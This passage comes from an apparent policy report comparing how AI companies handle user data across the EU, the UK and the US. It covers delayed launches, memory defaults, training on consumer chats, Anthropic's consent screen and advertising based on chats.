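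The researchers found that data protection rules, especially those on training with personal data, were the main regulatory barrier. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same contrast. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended.

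GovAI's four companies also don't include Apple, so the study probably understates how often competition law keeps AI products out of Europe. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch. According to TechRound, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, saying regulators interpret it as requiring nearly unlimited access to users' devices for AI systems.

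Markeviciute reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design rules. The delays were becoming less common by the time the study appeared. From January to May 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The companies may have become better at compliance, or regulators may have made the rules clearer. US export controls have since become another barrier, leading Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its strongest models.

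### Products that need the user's data

Quick access to models does not guarantee quick access to personal assistants. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can book trips and shop for its user, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It reached Britain in late November, about 11 weeks after the US launch (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*), and the EU on 7 December, after about 13 weeks (Meta, 2026, *Meet Muse*).

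Privacy law may not be the reason. Hutchinson mentions concern about what user data Muse can access, but an agent that books hotels also needs agreements with local companies. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, reports that local shopping and travel partners were still to come when Muse launched in the EU.

ChatGPT's memory is a clearer example. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats, but not in the EU, Britain or a few neighboring countries. Subscribers there got the feature four weeks later, and it was off by default. Elsewhere, it was on by default for subscribers who used memory. The default probably affected more people than the delay did, because many users never open their settings.

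Anthropic has chosen a different compromise for Claude. Its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory as on by default for all consumer plans and makes no exception for Europe. Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns that on. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains why someone might change this setting with the example of wanting Claude to remember a gluten allergy when it plans meals. Claude never saves some information, such as government ID numbers and immigration status.

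The topics Anthropic treats as sensitive closely match the categories that the GDPR protects most strongly. European law may therefore have shaped a default that Americans get too, though a company might also choose it to avoid unsettling its users. Users who delete a chat have to separately delete the memories Claude formed from it.

Google began to use its advantage in personal data in January 2026, when it introduced Personal Intelligence in the United States. The feature lets Gemini use people's Gmail, photos, YouTube activity and searches if they choose to connect them.

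### What companies do with consumers' chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of the American companies. The researchers read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and judged them largely by Californian law. They concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, counting Anthropic's change that autumn. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

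The table covers the four companies with the best-known assistants. The entries on retention for OpenAI, Google and Meta come from King and colleagues, and those companies may have changed their rules since. Anthropic's entries come from its more recent help pages, including *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?*

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How long it keeps chats | Memory across chats | Data from elsewhere |
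|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user opts out | No fixed limit for some | On by default, with the European exception at launch | Personalizes with connected accounts, but does not train on them directly |
| Anthropic | User has to choose, with "on" preselected | Up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years without direct identifiers if the user allows training | On by default, except for sensitive topics | Does not train on raw files from connected accounts |
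| Google | On unless the user opts out | 18 months by default, three years for chats that staff review | Available | May train on interactions with connected apps |
| Meta | On, with no clear opt-out in its American policies | No fixed limit for some | Available | May train on public posts and photos from its own apps |

In their text, King and colleagues describe no clear way to opt out of Google's training, but their summary table lists one. They found that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from users' chats before training on them.

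These findings describe policies, and a company may do less than its policy permits. When Meta writes that it "may" use something, an outsider can't tell whether or how often it does. The policies are still useful evidence of what a company wants to be free to do.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that AI companies increasingly write one policy for several legal systems. It found that they often cite the GDPR when they explain their legal basis or their transfers of data abroad, but that some are replacing references to particular laws with general wording. Mistral, a French AI company, uses the single term "Applicable Data Protection Law" for both the GDPR and California's law. A shared policy saves legal work, but the product may still behave differently in each place.

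### Anthropic's choice screen

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed, except for chats that users rated or Anthropic flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, announced that every consumer would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October, extended from 28 September, and after that could not use Claude until they chose.

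News reports disagree about whether Anthropic's use of chats for training was opt-in or opt-out. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reported that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically. Wheeler's (2025) *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues give one description in the main text of their study and the reverse in a footnote.

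The screen's design explains the confusion. According to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, the heading announced updated terms, and a big black button at the bottom read "Accept". A switch in smaller print allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions, and it was already on. A "Not now" button, which The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes as faint, let people postpone the decision until the deadline.

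BGR was right that Anthropic did not start training under the new terms before a person responded. But anyone who pressed the large button without reading the small print agreed to the training, so for people in a hurry the screen worked much like an opt-out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 users press "Accept" without reading, and the 40 who read the screen split evenly on whether to share their chats. With the switch already on, Anthropic gets the chats of 80 people, compared with 20 if the switch were off by default. The difference comes entirely from the 60 people who expressed no view. Anthropic has not published the real figures.

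The Decoder argues that the design breaks the GDPR, under which a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. That would settle the matter if Anthropic relied on consent, but Wheeler notes that the new policy also refers to a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI benefits society. If Anthropic trains on that basis, the balancing test applies, and the switch helps Anthropic's case because it gives users an easy way to object. No regulator is known to have ruled on the screen.

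Allowing training also lets Anthropic keep a user's chats for up to five years in a form that no longer directly identifies the person. If the user later opts out, Anthropic leaves the old chats out of future training runs, but not out of those already under way. It does not train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training.

### Chats and advertising

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's AI chats to choose the posts and ads they see in most of the world, but not in the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to The Star's *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025). For example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots (Meta, 2025).

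Meta said at the time that it hoped to extend the change everywhere soon. As of early December 2026, it is not known to have done so in any of the three places.

The Digital Markets Act can't explain the whole list, because it does not apply in Britain or South Korea. All three have a strict privacy law and a regulator willing to use it. South Korea's regulator had fined Meta about $15 million in November 2024 for using sensitive data, such as religion and sexual orientation, in advertising. Brazil also has a law much like the GDPR, but Meta did not exclude the country. As with delayed models, companies seem to respond both to the text of the law and to how they expect a regulator to act.

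Everywhere else, Meta promised not to show people ads based on chats about topics such as their health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. It did not extend that promise to the posts and videos it recommends. Meta also excluded WhatsApp conversations from personalization unless the user had linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts.

In June 2026 Meta announced that it would use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalize their feeds and its AI's answers. It already used this data to choose ads. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the change would begin in July in the United States and several other countries. People can turn off the personalization, but Meta still collects the data.

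ChatGPT began showing ads to some Americans in February 2026. The ads expanded to Europe six months later, in August, according to GadgetBond's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in 31 European markets* (2026) and Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

Ads in a chatbot may be easier to offer under strict privacy law partly because they can work without a profile of the user. The image GadgetBond published shows ChatGPT giving advice on coffee machines, followed by a labeled ad for an espresso machine. What the person wants to buy is clear from the question alone. Meta's plan uses information from a conversation to shape what the person later sees on Facebook and Instagram, which is closer to the profiling that privacy law restricts.

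Anthropic shows no ads in Claude, and restated that policy in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* when it revised its terms in July 2026. It earns money from subscriptions and business customers, so it gives up less by avoiding advertising than Meta would. The policy applies in every country, and privacy laws had little influence on it.

### Why business customers get better terms

Companies usually exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial plans, its special plans for schools and governments, or developers who use Claude through its API. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises to delete those developers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, and allows agreements under which it keeps nothing.

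King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers, but not ordinary consumers, get privacy by default. Payment can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic also showed its choice screen to its paying Pro and Max subscribers.

Bargaining power is a better explanation, even though not every customer negotiates. A hobbyist who spends $5 on API access has no power over Anthropic, yet gets the commercial terms. A large customer worried about its files could refuse to sign, and offering all business customers the same basic promise is simpler for an AI company than negotiating it with each one. Small businesses therefore benefit from large ones' ability to refuse. Individual consumers could leave too, but few would do so over a training setting, and they have no purchasing department to make that decision for all of them at once.

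The law also contributes. When a company handles personal data on behalf of a business, the GDPR generally treats it as a "processor", which may use the data only as the business instructs. Training the company's own models would be a separate purpose that needs its own justification. This is a strong reason for the difference in Europe but a weaker one in the United States, where businesses get much the same promise and the fear of losing customers probably matters more.

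Recent changes at Anthropic show that businesses have less of this power when no other model is as good. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations with which it had agreed to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The rule applies on every platform that offers those models, so a business that wants them can't avoid it by buying through Amazon or Google. Anthropic keeps this data to detect misuse, so the case doesn't suggest that businesses would also accept training on it.

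Memory defaults have changed in the same direction. In August 2026, each member of a business account had to turn memory on to use it. For most organizations created since 31 October, memory is on by default, though administrators can still turn it off for everyone.

### Late, switched off or missing

Some older products were delayed longer than the recent ones. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, arrived nine months late and were at first available in only eight EU countries. The reasons for delay in the table are judgments, and several products were probably delayed for more than one reason.

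| Product or feature | In the EU, compared with the United States | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| New models from four leading companies, January to May 2026 | Same time | No delay to explain |
| Claude's memory | Same default | No difference to explain |
| Training on consumers' chats | Broadly the same defaults | EU regulators accept legitimate interest as a possible basis |
| Meta's chatbots in its apps | 18 months late | Privacy law, at least in part |
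| Google's AI Overviews | Nine months late | Regulation, though which law is unclear |
| Ads in ChatGPT | About half a year late | Unclear |
| Meta's Muse agent | 13 weeks late | Unclear |
| ChatGPT's memory of all past chats | Four weeks late, and off by default | Privacy law |
| Ads based on chats with Meta AI | Missing | Privacy law, perhaps with competition law |
| Siri AI on iPhones | Missing at launch | Competition law, according to Apple |

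Even temporary delays put users at a disadvantage. Euronews notes that by the time a product reaches the EU, people elsewhere may already have built their work around it and started earning money from it. Someone who gets Muse 13 weeks late loses that time with it, and a business may lose customers to a foreign competitor that started using it earlier.

Privacy law seems to have kept only one feature out of the EU altogether, the use of AI chats to personalize advertising. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalize advertising with users' data without their consent. Meta would therefore probably have to ask before using AI chats this way, and few people agree to personalized advertising when a company asks them plainly. For training, however, the Cologne court accepted legitimate interest with a right to object. A European who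 tells Meta AI about a hiking trip may therefore help train its next model, but Meta should not use the conversation to show them ads for boots.
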